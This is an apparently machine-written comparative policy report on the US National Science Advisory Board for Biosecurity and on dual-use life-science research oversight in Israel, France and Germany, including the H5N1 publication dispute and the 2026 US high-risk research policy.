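# The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity compared with dual-use research oversight in other countries

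## What does the US advisory board do, and what would it mean to copy it?

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the United States government on biological research whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. The government created it in 2004, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs its meetings and supplies its staff. Israel, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have handled the same problem in different ways, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has issued guidance for all countries. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of the NIH office that supports the board, told a Senate committee that many other governments draw on the US approach. That may well be true, but a government can borrow American definitions or rules without setting up a similar board.

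### Four terms

Dual-use research is research done for legitimate purposes whose results, materials or methods could also be used to do harm. For example, research on how a flu virus adapts to mammals can help others spot dangerous strains in poultry, but it could also help someone make such a strain. Taken literally, this definition covers a lot of ordinary microbiology.

Governments therefore work with a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or security on a large scale. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds in *High Risk Research* (2026) that research falls in this class if one can reasonably anticipate that it will yield something open to such misuse. An unexpected result can thus turn ordinary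 work into DURC halfway through a project.

Biosafety means protection against accidents, such as a worker's infection or a leak from a containment room. Biosecurity means protection against theft or deliberate misuse of dangerous organisms, technologies or knowledge. The US created the board because even a laboratory with excellent filters and locked freezers can publish a method that helps an attacker.

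### From the Fink report to the charter

In 2001 an Australian team reported that adding one immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, produced a virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. The anthrax letters followed, and in 2002 an American team built poliovirus from made-to-order DNA. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, asked a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider what should change. In October 2003 the council released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report.

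The Fink committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be discussed before anyone starts them. These would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted institutions to do the first review, through the biosafety committees they already ran for genetic engineering, and journals to police publication themselves. It also proposed a national board to advise the government and give scientists and security officials a place to talk.

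The US government set up the national board that the Fink committee had proposed ten years before it required the local review that was also part of the proposal. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, announced the board in March 2004, and the members first met in June 2005. A 2014 policy first made local review of dual-use experiments a federal requirement.

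HHS set up the board by charter, and Congress has since written it into law. The charter, posted on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, gives section 404O of the Public Health Service Act as its legal authority. It also cites a 2006 law on pandemic preparedness, which lets the health secretary ask the board about training and capacity in maximum-containment laboratories. The secretary could not abolish the board unless Congress changed the law, but could keep it quiet by leaving seats empty.

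The board has at most 25 voting members, whom the secretary appoints for terms of up to four years. They come from fields such as virology, public health, plant health, law enforcement, ethics and scientific publishing, and they serve as individuals. Alongside them sit non-voting officials, at least one each from:

- the departments of health, defence, agriculture, homeland security, energy and state;
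- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP);
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012) and *NSABB Charter* (2016) both required every member to hold a security clearance of Secret or higher, but the 2024 charter does not.

The board advises the health secretary, the NIH director and other federal agencies with a stake in the subject. It has little independence in choosing what to advise them on. The secretary can direct it to new issues, and in practice its assignments have also come from OSTP and the National Security Council. An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and every agenda. The budget is tiny: $147,127 a year for members' pay, travel and other running costs, plus a fifth of one staff member's time at $43,539. The charter foresees about three meetings a year, yet NIH lists 28 between June 2005 and November 2024,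 with none in 2013, 2018, 2019 or 2021. (The list is not quite complete, since it omits a closed session in March 2012 that turned out to be the most important the board ever held.)

The charter gives the board no power to approve, change or stop an experiment. Funding agencies decide which research to fund, institutions supervise work in their laboratories, and journals decide what to publish.

### The H5N1 dispute

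H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not pass easily from person to person. Two NIH-funded teams tested whether it could gain that ability. At Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's group gave the virus a few chosen mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic flu virus, which also spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, so both results suggested that H5N1 might evolve naturally to spread through the air between people.

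Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the board to review both before publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals, for the first time, to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

The advice was not binding, and it was hard to put into practice. Flu laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a good claim to the missing details, because they could use them to check local strains, but no system existed for sharing the details with some people and not others. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu researchers. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, during which the public could hear an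 explanation and experts could check the biosafety conditions.

Two expert groups had reached opposite conclusions about the same experiments within about two months. Their membership probably explains some of the difference, since people whose job is tracking flu see the benefits of the data before the risks. The facts had also become clearer, because Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it.

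The government then sent the board revised versions of both papers. After a session on 29 and 30 March 2012, which included a classified briefing, the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's paper after some further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he had obtained an export licence that the Dutch government required. The affair also prompted the German government to ask its national ethics council for an inquiry.

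Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to NIH that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting had been chosen to produce that result. Whether or not he was right, NIH was in an awkward position, because it had paid for both studies and its staff control the board's agenda.

The other weakness was that the review came late. The viruses already existed when the board first read the papers, so only the text was still open to debate. Reviewers could have considered whether to make the viruses at all if they had assessed the work before the grants were awarded.

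### The rules that followed

On 29 March 2012, the day the board's closed session began, the government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). It required federal agencies to review the research they funded and identify any work that combined one of 15 dangerous agents and toxins with one of seven types of experiment. The seven types closely followed the Fink committee's list. The 2014 policy extended this duty to universities and other institutions that took federal money, and required each to have its own review committee.

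In the autumn of 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The dispute was over "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait and is mostly harmless. To distinguish the dangerous kind, according to GAO, the board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" in 2016 for work that could generate pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Guidance from OSTP in 2017 told departments how to review such proposals before funding them. It left the reviews to the departments' own reviewers and gave the board no role. Outsiders have found the process hard to follow, and in 2023 GAO asked HHS to disclose more about who its reviewers are and how they apply their criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

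OSTP and the National Security Council later asked the board to review the whole set of rules, and it reported in March 2023. In May 2024 the government combined the DURC and pandemic-pathogen policies into a single policy, due to take effect a year later. The process is the same each time. Officials ask a question, the board answers, and officials write the rule. The board is most useful in this role. Wolinetz seems right to list its recommendations as one input among several, alongside congressional action, interagency committees and commissioned reports.

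### After May 2025

The 2024 policy did not take effect as planned on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear in the meantime whether the older policies still applied. In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for projects it judged to be dangerous gain-of-function research.

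OSTP approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Six of the Fink committee's seven concerns reappear in some form among those outcomes. The policy drops the fixed list of agents, so coverage now depends on what an experiment might do, whatever organism it starts from. A second ban covers research in any country that the government lists as being of concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by any institution or individual it lists as such.

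Proposals that might lead to one of the seven outcomes go through a longer procedure. The lead scientist must attest in writing whether a proposal falls in this group. If it does, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps prepare an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. The funding agency sends these to a single new "independent third-party review body" for the whole government, which should answer within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said the rules did not apply. Breaking the rules can lead to the loss of current funding and a ban of up to five years on new federal life-science funding.

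In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology, the main US professional society for microbiologists, objected that the policy's broad categories would impede work on infectious diseases and future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The objection has some force, because researchers also change a microbe's host range or drug resistance to study those traits. The policy's effect will depend largely on how the reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

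Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body, but it is not clear whether they have. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps projects that NIH had already paused on hold until NIH issues its own requirements.

The new policy does not mention the NSABB. On 1 September 2026 the board's official page listed five voting members out of a possible 25, and eleven non-voting officials. Its last listed meeting was on 21 November 2024. HHS filed the charter shown there on 7 April 2024, and a charter lapses after two years unless HHS renews it. NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) gave advance public notice of an earlier renewal. No such notice has been found for 2026. This suggests the charter may have lapsed, but it is weak evidence because HHS could have renewed the charter without updating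 the web page. According to PolicyRisk's *§283r National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, a summary of the statute updated on 5 April 2026, the law still required a board days before the two years ran out.

The board also has an unfinished assignment to work out how computer models and biological datasets, including AI tools that design biological molecules, could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, and which safeguards would reduce the risk while hindering research as little as possible. The assignment takes its goals and definitions from the 2024 policy, which no longer exists. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that OSTP will convene officials from across government to monitor the same subject.

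### Five tests for a copy

A foreign committee's name may not show whether it does the same job as the NSABB, even if the name includes "biosecurity". Five tests help to identify the committees that do.

A board's **legal basis** affects how easily a government can drop it. The board may provide **policy advice or project review**. Advice means helping to write rules, while review means applying them to particular experiments, which takes more staff and regular meetings. Whether it has **advisory or binding power** depends on who can enforce a refusal. The **stage of research covered** can be the proposal, the running experiment or the finished paper, and the H5N1 case showed how few options remain once a paper is finished. The **mix of scientists and security officials**, including who votes and who only attends, affects which dangers and benefits are considered.

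By these tests, the United States now has two quite different models, at least on paper, and only the older one has existed long enough for anyone to have copied it.

| Test | NSABB | Review body under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Charter since 2004, later also a statute | Executive policy, with no statute of its own |
| Policy advice or project review | Policy advice; individual papers only on request | Review of individual proposals |
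| Advisory or binding power | Advisory | Review is compulsory; the result is a recommendation to the funding agency |
| Stage of research covered | Whatever the government asks about; finished papers in the H5N1 case | Before funding |
| Mix of scientists and security officials | Outside experts vote; officials attend without a vote | Officials and experts sit together; police, defence and intelligence agencies can supply information |

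## Which countries set up a national biosecurity council of their own?

Israel and France both set up national biosecurity councils. Israel's was created by a 2008 law that makes it a crime to study certain dangerous microbes without approval. France created a small advisory council by decree in 2015. Much more is known about the Israeli council, including how much of the 2008 law Israel has failed to carry out.

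### Israel's steering committee

The president of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities and the head of Israel's National Security Council jointly appointed a steering committee, which worked from November 2005 to January 2007. Alex Keynan of the Academy chaired it. Most members were life scientists from Israeli universities and hospitals, but a law professor and a retired judge also served. David Friedman, of the Institute for National Security Studies, represented the National Security Council and coordinated the work.

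The Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Biotechnological Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2008), whose title is almost the same as the Fink report's, described Israel as having good biosafety but hardly any biosecurity. A 2003 survey had counted nearly 500 sites of biological research, development or manufacturing that might be relevant to bioterrorism, but no single authority knew what they all held or studied. The industry ministry's chief scientist refused to give the report's committee even a list of private companies in the field, saying it was commercially confidential, so the committee had little to recommend for industry.

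The Israeli report adopted the US Fink committee's seven kinds of experiment as its list of sensitive research, and the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins as its first list of organisms to control. It then made ten recommendations, most of which built on the biosafety committees that Israeli universities already had. These would become "biosafety and biosecurity committees". A scientist seeking a grant would state whether the project fell into one of the seven categories and, if it did, explain why it should go ahead. The committee's chair would approve or refuse the project, and research funders would require that approval before paying. A new National Biosecurity Council of 15 members, under the Ministry of Health, would set policy, supervise the institutions and advise on unclear or disputed cases.

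The steering committee was more cautious about controlling publication. One of its recommendations was headed "Oversight and Approval of the Publication of Information Generated by Dual-Use Research", but its text placed nearly all control at the proposal stage. After that, scientists were to police themselves and abandon work that was clearly dangerous, while institutions and journal editors could influence how results were published. The committee thought external oversight would threaten academic freedom.

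It also expected new legislation to be slow, so it asked ministries to issue orders in the meantime. But the Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave a bill based on the recommendations its first reading before the report went to press, and passed the law on 4 November 2008. Sixteen years later, the health minister had still not issued the detailed rules.

### The 2008 law, step by step

The Knesset's *חוק הסדרת מחקרים במחוללי מחלות ביולוגיים, התשס"ט–2008* (2008), in English the Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law, covers bacteria, viruses, fungi, prions and toxins that can cause disease in people and are listed at the end of the law. The list clearly derives from the steering committee's appendix, since it repeats some of its misspellings, such as "Menangele" for Menangle virus.

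An institution first needs recognition from the director-general of the Ministry of Health, who consults the Council and must find that the work would not endanger state security or the public. Anyone who holds or studies a listed pathogen outside a recognised institution faces up to three years in prison.

A recognised institution still needs a committee's approval before it acquires a listed pathogen or starts an experiment with one. If the director-general agrees, an institution such as a large university can use an internal committee of three of its own senior researchers, who must consult its security and safety officers. All others, such as small companies, apply to a single external committee of Council members: three scientists and the representatives of the health ministry, the industry ministry and the police.

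The committee must be convinced that the work will not endanger state security, public safety or public health. It must consider whether the research aims to make the agent more harmful, harder to detect, or more resistant to drugs, disinfectants or physical conditions. The lead researcher must swear that they have no conviction for a security offence. The committee may not refuse a request that it could approve with conditions.

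The committee then has three days to report its approval to the director-general, who has 14 days to suspend it. After a suspension, the director-general has 21 days to reach a decision. Institutions and researchers can also appeal a committee's decision to the director-general.

Work on unlisted organisms needs no approval at the start. But a scientist who finds that such an organism has become more virulent, more transmissible or able to infect humans must stop and apply to a committee for permission to continue. This rule covers unexpected results, such as the Australian mousepox team's. In special cases the committee can let the work continue under instructions while it decides. The law also bans research whose only purpose is to cause or worsen disease, or to make it harder to prevent or treat, with a penalty of up to four years in prison.

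Israel's Council for Research into Biological Disease Agents has 15 members. Six, including the chair, are scientists whom the health minister picks from lists supplied by universities and hospitals. Five represent the ministries of health, science, environment, agriculture and industry, three represent the police, the defence ministry and the National Security Council, and one represents the Manufacturers' Association. The Council advises the minister on rules and on the list of pathogens, and advises the director-general on which institutions to recognise. It also approves the committees' working rules and supervises how they apply the law. It must meet at least three times a year and report annually to the minister and to the Knesset's science committee.

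None of this applies to the defence establishment, which follows instructions from its own senior officials.

### What the law left out

| Steering committee's recommendation | In the 2008 law? |
|---|---|
| A 15-member council under the Ministry of Health | Yes, but without the public representative the committee wanted |
| Training and awareness for scientists | Yes, as a task of the Council |
| The US agent list as a starting point | Yes, for agents that cause disease in humans |
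| Yearly review of the list by the council | No; the minister changes the list with the consent of a Knesset committee |
| Upgraded biosafety committees | Partly; new committees of researchers consult the safety officer |
| Review of every proposal in the seven Fink categories | Only for listed agents; for others, only after a worrying result |
| Biosecurity approval as a condition of research grants | No |
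| Control of imports and local sales of dual-use equipment | No |
| A dedicated budget | No |
| An independent evaluation after two to three years | No |
| Oversight of publication | No |

The steering committee had wanted scientists to consider what an experiment might do, whatever organism they used, but under the law the first test is whether the organism is on a list. An Israeli scientist could therefore plan to make an unlisted virus spread more easily and would need no approval until the plan succeeded.

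The law's silence on publication was probably deliberate. Bracha Rager (spelled Reger in some English sources), a microbiologist, sat on the steering committee and later chaired the Council. In *The "double-edged sword" of scientific research and publication*, she wrote that the law had left the question open. She thought it was almost impossible to supervise scientific publications, and unacceptable to put a further burden on Israeli scientists, who compete with the rest of the world. Many scientists would agree with her, but a dangerous method can help an attacker as soon as a journal publishes it.

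### How the Council has worked

The Knesset Science and Technology Committee's *פרוטוקול מס' 36 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2015), the minutes of a hearing on 29 December, records that institutions had submitted hardly any research for approval. Amos Panet, a virologist and the Council's first chair, remembered one or two applications during his term. His successor, Rager, said that scientists often did not know what to submit or how, and she agreed with the committee's chair that some might be working without approval. The Council had only recently found someone to carry out inspections, and its members were unpaid. The report under discussion was only the second that the Knesset committee had received, although the law requires one every year.

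The list borrowed from the US also caused problems. Panet said the drafters had started from it because they assumed the Americans knew what they were doing, which he now thought was perhaps not always true. Some entries made little sense for Israel, and some agents that should have been listed were missing. He gave HIV as an example of a deadly virus that doesn't belong on any such list, because nobody could use the way it spreads as a weapon. But the list was part of a criminal law, so changing it required a formal legal procedure.

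In 2017 the science news site Hayadan reported on another hearing, at which a health ministry lawyer said a change usually took a few months. Rager wanted to add antibiotic-resistant bacteria quickly. She also complained that the law, unlike the American rules, had no minimum quantity for toxins, so it covered even studies that needed only a trace of botulinum toxin, the substance in Botox.

The fullest check on the system is *Aspects of Preventing the Leakage of Biological Pathogens* (2025), by the State Comptroller of Israel, the country's state auditor. Between August and November 2024 the auditors examined the health ministry, the Council and its external committee, the National Security Council, the defence ministry and the police. They also looked at several institutions with laboratories, and sent questions about security to the laboratories of all 43 recognised institutions. Only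 24 replied, and six of these said they held no pathogens, which left 18 detailed answers. The 18 included all four laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment.

A Knesset subcommittee released only parts of the audit, to protect state security. The published parts describe gaps at "some" or "several" laboratories in risk surveys, staff screening, emergency plans or the declarations about security convictions, but do not give the number of laboratories or the severity of the gaps. The laboratories that did not respond may have had worse gaps, or may have held nothing worth reporting.

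The findings about the system as a whole do not depend on who replied. No health minister had issued regulations on how to carry out the law or supervise laboratories, although the law calls for them. The only regulations issued, in 2017 and 2020, updated the list of pathogens. The Council had written working rules and a security procedure for pathogen stores, but these had no basis in regulations.

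The auditors also found that 22 of the 43 institutions had no internal committee. This is legal, because the external committee, made up of six Council members, covers them, and institutions without pathogens have nothing to approve. But it leaves the external committee responsible for about half the recognised institutions in the country, and the auditors found that it had not fully followed its own rules. Rager had told the Knesset in 2015 that most institutions had their own committee.

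The State Comptroller also found that no arrangement existed for passing relevant intelligence to the Council, although the police, the defence ministry and the National Security Council all have seats on it. The police and the National Security Council disagreed about which of them was responsible for the security side of scientific publications. The Council had not discussed how to regulate the publication of dual-use results since the law passed in 2008, even during the H5N1 dispute. The State Comptroller recommended that it now do so, after hearing from academics and the security services. The auditors also faulted the health ministry for doing nothing to regulate synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological systems), even though the Council had seen a need to act.

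### Was Israel the only country with such a law?

At the 2017 hearing, Rager said that Israel was the only country with a law in this field, while the United States had various laws that covered parts of it. She had made a narrower claim in 2015, that only Israel had a single dedicated law rather than several that touched on the subject.

Denmark is a counterexample to both versions. It passed its own biosecurity law in 2008, which requires a licence to hold certain dangerous biological agents and related materials. A licence mainly determines who may hold a pathogen, and is less useful for judging whether a particular experiment is wise. A much narrower form of Rager's claim may well be true, that Israel was the only country with a law combining control of pathogens with a research council and a committee that must approve each experiment.

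Rager also told the Knesset in 2015 that members of an American committee kept asking how Israel's system worked, because it was based on a law. The minutes do not include the committee's name, but her description fits the NSABB.

Lev and Rager-Zisman (2014) concluded that existing policies in the United States and Israel could reduce many of the risks of dual-use research, although more work was needed, especially at the global level. Rager-Zisman is the Bracha Rager mentioned earlier, so this is partly an insider's assessment, and it looks generous after the 2025 audit. *Biosecurity as a boundary object*, a comparison of one case from each country, found similar policies but different concerns behind them. The American debate was about the relationship between science and society. Similar policies therefore don't necessarily mean that one country copied the other.

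### France's advisory council

France's National Advisory Council for Biosecurity is much smaller than Israel's council. It has six members, three from government and three nominated by the French Academy of Sciences, so officials and scientists have equal weight, unlike in the NSABB.

It is unclear what the French council has produced, whether it is still active, or whether its founders had the American board in mind. France created the council, which advises on the same subject, eleven years after the United States created its board and three years after the H5N1 dispute. That timing fits a response to the dispute as well as an imitation of the board.

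### The two councils compared

| Test | Israel | France |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law of 2008 | A decree of 2015 |
| Policy advice or project review | Both; Council members also sit on the external review committee | Policy advice; any role in reviewing projects is unclear |
| Advisory or binding power | The Council mostly advises; committee decisions are binding, with criminal penalties | Advisory |
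| Stage of research covered | Before work starts, and after an unexpected result | Unclear |
| Mix of scientists and security officials | Six academic scientists, eight officials (three from security bodies) and one industry representative | Three members from government, three nominated by the Academy of Sciences |

An Israeli scientist who proposed Ron Fouchier's experiment would have needed a committee's approval before working with the virus, because highly pathogenic avian influenza is on the Israeli list. The committee would have had to consider whether the aim was to make the virus more harmful, and the director-general could have suspended an approval. After the dispute, Rager argued in Hayadan that the Israeli law already covered almost all the changes then proposed for American policy, as long as the authorities enforced it.

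She had a point about timing, because an Israeli committee would have seen the proposal early enough to refuse it. But the first decision might have rested with three researchers from the applicant's own institution, who could not refuse the work if imposing conditions would make it acceptable.

It is less clear whether the law would have covered Yoshihiro Kawaoka's hybrid virus from the start. The law also covers components of listed agents, but the virus carried only one protein from H5N1, which may not have been enough. If it was not, the duty to stop and apply would have begun only when the ferrets started to infect each other through the air.

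The Israeli system would have had almost no control over either paper once it was written, because the Council has no power over publication. Dutch-style export controls would probably not have helped either, because Israel's 2004 export order exempted information about biological agents used in medical research.

France's council could have advised the government on either study, at whatever stage the government consulted it. As an advisory body, it could not have stopped the experiment or the paper. With three members from each side, it might also have struggled to agree on its advice.

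## What did the German Ethics Council propose, and what did Germany adopt?

The German Ethics Council proposed a law that would require scientists to consult a national commission before starting dual-use research of concern (DURC). Germany has not passed such a law or set up the commission. Instead, its universities and research institutes have created more than 120 committees, which advise researchers but cannot stop them.

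### The government's question

The Ethics Council is an independent body that advises the German parliament, the government and the public on ethical questions in science and medicine. Under a 2007 law, it has 26 members, half nominated by parliament and half by the government, and none may sit in either. It does not specialize in biosecurity, and its subjects range from embryo research to organ donation.

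The German government commissioned the Council's opinion in July 2012, a month after *Science* published Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper. The Council's chair, Woopen (2014), said in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“* that the government wanted to know above all whether the existing codes of conduct in science and industry were a good enough basis for funding research and handling its results.

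The German Ethics Council (2013) questioned nine experts at a public hearing on 25 April 2013. The virologist Hans-Dieter Klenk said that experiments that change how dangerous a virus is were indispensable, and that a ban on research or publication was unacceptable. Elisabeth Knust, a vice-president of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research, said that checks before funding already worked well. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argued against leaving the matter to scientists alone, because their job is to find things out and so they will always be reluctant to turn a project down. The constitutional lawyer Thomas Würtenberger found biosecurity committees acceptable as long as courts could review their decisions.

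### Five recommendations

The German Ethics Council presented its opinion, *Biosecurity*, on 7 May 2014. It found that Germany had many rules against laboratory accidents but no coherent system against misuse. Codes of conduct didn't fill the gap, because each covered only some researchers and most were vague. A university scientist with no DFG money and no partner in the Max Planck Society, a large network of research institutes, could fall outside all of them. Projects funded by federal ministries also fell outside them.

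The Council recommended:

- more teaching about biosecurity, since only one of 22 German universities that answered a survey had a course module on it for life scientists;
- a national code of conduct for all public and private research institutions;
- funding for DURC only if the project leader accepts the code and the new commission has not voted against the project;
- a law that defines DURC, creates the commission and obliges researchers to consult it;
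- international work towards a common definition and, if possible, a similar commission for the European Union.

### The proposed DURC Commission

The commission would have included life scientists, security experts and people from civil society with biosecurity expertise. The Council left it to legislation to set the number of members and how they would be chosen. It suggested attaching the commission to an existing body such as the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute.

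Researchers would first check their own projects and document the result. Any project they judged to be DURC would go to the commission. The Council listed ten types of work to be covered. Seven were the Fink committee's, in slightly different words. The other three were making a microbe more stable, making a population more susceptible to it, and creating dangerous new organisms or reviving eradicated ones. Most of the ten types applied only to listed agents. The commission would maintain the list of agents itself, so Germany would have avoided the slow legal procedure that Israel must follow to change its list.

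The duty to consult would have applied in companies as well as universities. The commission would have weighed benefits against risks, looked for safer ways to reach the same goal, and advised on monitoring, collaborations and publication before voting. It would also have collected tips from whistleblowers and reported every year on its work.

The Council wanted public and private funders to refuse any project that the commission had rejected, and to write the commission's conditions into their grants. In its press release, the German Ethics Council (2014) went as far as to call funding "contingent on approval". But a negative vote would not have made the research illegal, so a company that paid for its own research could have consulted the commission, been rejected and gone ahead.

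Some members of the Council thought consultation was too weak. They wanted a federal authority to approve or refuse each project, and suggested the approval procedure in Germany's Genetic Engineering Act as a model. The majority's plan left open the option of requiring approval later, since the government would report to parliament every four years on whether consultation was enough.

Members also disagreed about the most dangerous experiments. Some wanted the commission to reject any project likely to make a microbe so virulent that its escape would cause a serious epidemic, unless the work would probably bring a direct, concrete and overriding benefit to human health. Others preferred to judge every case on its merits. Under the first rule, an applicant proposing H5N1-type work would have had to show a probable benefit of this kind and could not have relied on the general value of knowing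 more about flu.

The Council estimated that Germany had fewer than ten DURC projects a year, which would have given the commission little work. It based this estimate on a single US review, in which NIH examined 381 projects it funded and 404 of its own that involved agents covered by the 2012 US policy, and classified ten of the funded ones as DURC. The Council reasoned that Germany must have fewer because it spends less on research. But the US review covered only NIH projects and 15 agents, while the Council wanted a longer list of experiments and had not settled its list of agents. The true number could well have been higher, though a single commission could probably still have handled it.

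### What the Council took from the United States

The Council described the NSABB as a central scientific commission that considers questions at the government's request and can be asked to assess individual projects. It also used the board's definition of DURC, which it called internationally recognised.

The German Ethics Council cited German precedents and did not present the NSABB as a model for the German commission. For the duty to seek advice, it cited medicine, where German doctors must consult an ethics committee before they begin research on people. For the stricter alternative, it cited genetic engineering law. Both precedents concern the review of single projects, which the NSABB has seldom done.

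### The rival plan

The DFG and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, had set up their own working group in 2013. Their recommendations are dated 28 May 2014, three weeks after the Council's opinion. The two organisations asked researchers to go beyond obeying the law by analysing the risk of misuse, reducing it, considering the effects of publication and, in rare cases, abandoning a project. They asked institutions to write ethics rules and set up a committee for ethics in security-relevant research, known by its German abbreviation, KEF.

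This plan was broader than the Council's because it covered every discipline, from virology to research on disinformation. But it was also much less strict, with no new law and no national body to vote on projects.

The DFG and the Leopoldina set up a joint committee to support the KEFs, and it first met in February 2015. Their presiding boards appoint its members, normally 12 scholars, for three years. The committee publishes model rules, surveys the KEFs and brings them together. The institutions handle individual cases, although the Leopoldina can form a special working group for a case that a KEF cannot judge properly.

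| Test | NSABB | Proposed DURC Commission | KEFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Charter, later also a statute | A federal law, never passed | Each institution's own rules; some state laws call for ethics committees |
| Policy advice or project review | Policy advice; individual papers on request | Mainly project review | Project review |
| Advisory or binding power | Advisory | Compulsory consultation; a negative vote would block funding | Advisory |
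| Stage of research covered | Whatever the government asks about | Before and during the work, and at publication | The same |
| Mix of scientists and security officials | Outside experts vote; officials attend | Life scientists, security experts and civil society | Mainly academics, with a lawyer and an ethicist; no reserved seat for security |

### Law or self-governance?

Germany's constitution allows the state to restrict freedom of research only to protect another constitutional value, such as life and health. Opponents of regulation argued that bioterrorism was too abstract a danger to justify restrictions, and that people would also be harmed if abandoning research delayed a vaccine. Supporters replied that the threat to life was real enough. The Council favored precaution. It reasoned that experience gives some idea of how often laboratories have accidents, but that there is almost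 no basis for estimating how often someone will misuse a published result.

The DFG and the Leopoldina object that laws can steer research only to a limited extent, because methods keep changing and nobody can reliably predict results. They argue that scientists know the subject better and can adapt faster. This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of experiments into a statute, but a weaker one against the Council's plan, which would have let experts judge each project and update the list of agents.

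The Council and the joint committee both claimed to offer legal certainty. The Council wanted a statutory definition so that every researcher in the country would know when to ask for advice. The joint committee says that a KEF's opinion gives researchers certainty about how to act, but it refuses to set general criteria or "red lines" and wants each case judged locally. Two universities could therefore give opposite answers to the same proposal.

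The sharpest disagreement is about independence. Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist, argued in *BMC Medical Ethics* in 2018 that biosecurity concerns far more people than the scientific community, so professional self-regulation needs to be supplemented by legal oversight. The DFG and the Leopoldina's arguments about expertise and flexibility do not really answer this point. A KEF may be free from instructions, as their model rules require, but its members still have to tell colleagues at their own institution to drop a project. A national commission would have been more distant from the researchers, and its security experts would have had knowledge that few professors have.

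The Council had the stronger case on enforcement, at least in theory, because self-governance does not create a legal duty that applies to everyone. It can still be partly enforced, since funders and publishers increasingly ask for a KEF's opinion and an employer can write a code of conduct into contracts.

### What Germany adopted

By mid-2018 more than 70 institutions had a KEF. The federal government treated self-regulation as a first step, which left a law possible later. On 1 September 2024 there were at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, advising more than 300 institutions, according to the joint committee's fifth progress report, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024). The number had begun to level off. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*,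 a guide for KEFs published in 2026, puts it at more than 120 at the end of 2025. About a third of these institutions rely on an ordinary ethics committee that has also taken on the role of a KEF.

Germany adopted parts of the Council's programme in a milder form. The DFG asks applicants who see a direct risk of serious misuse to explain the risks and benefits, and to attach a KEF's opinion if their university requires one. The federal research ministry has gone further in some funding calls, for example in the bioeconomy, by requiring applicants to involve their KEF if they have one. The higher education laws of Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein also call for the involvement of research ethics committees.

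The KEFs discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and rejected at least nine outright. The exact totals are unknown because many institutions did not answer the surveys. Only 72 of 142 contact people replied to the latest one, which covered 2022 and 2023. Their institutions had 59 KEFs, of which 11 had discussed a total of 30 cases and the other 48 had apparently discussed none.

That could mean that worrying research is rare, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude, or that researchers do not know whom to ask. The contact people rated the visibility of their own KEF below 50 per cent on average, and a quarter rated it below 30 per cent.

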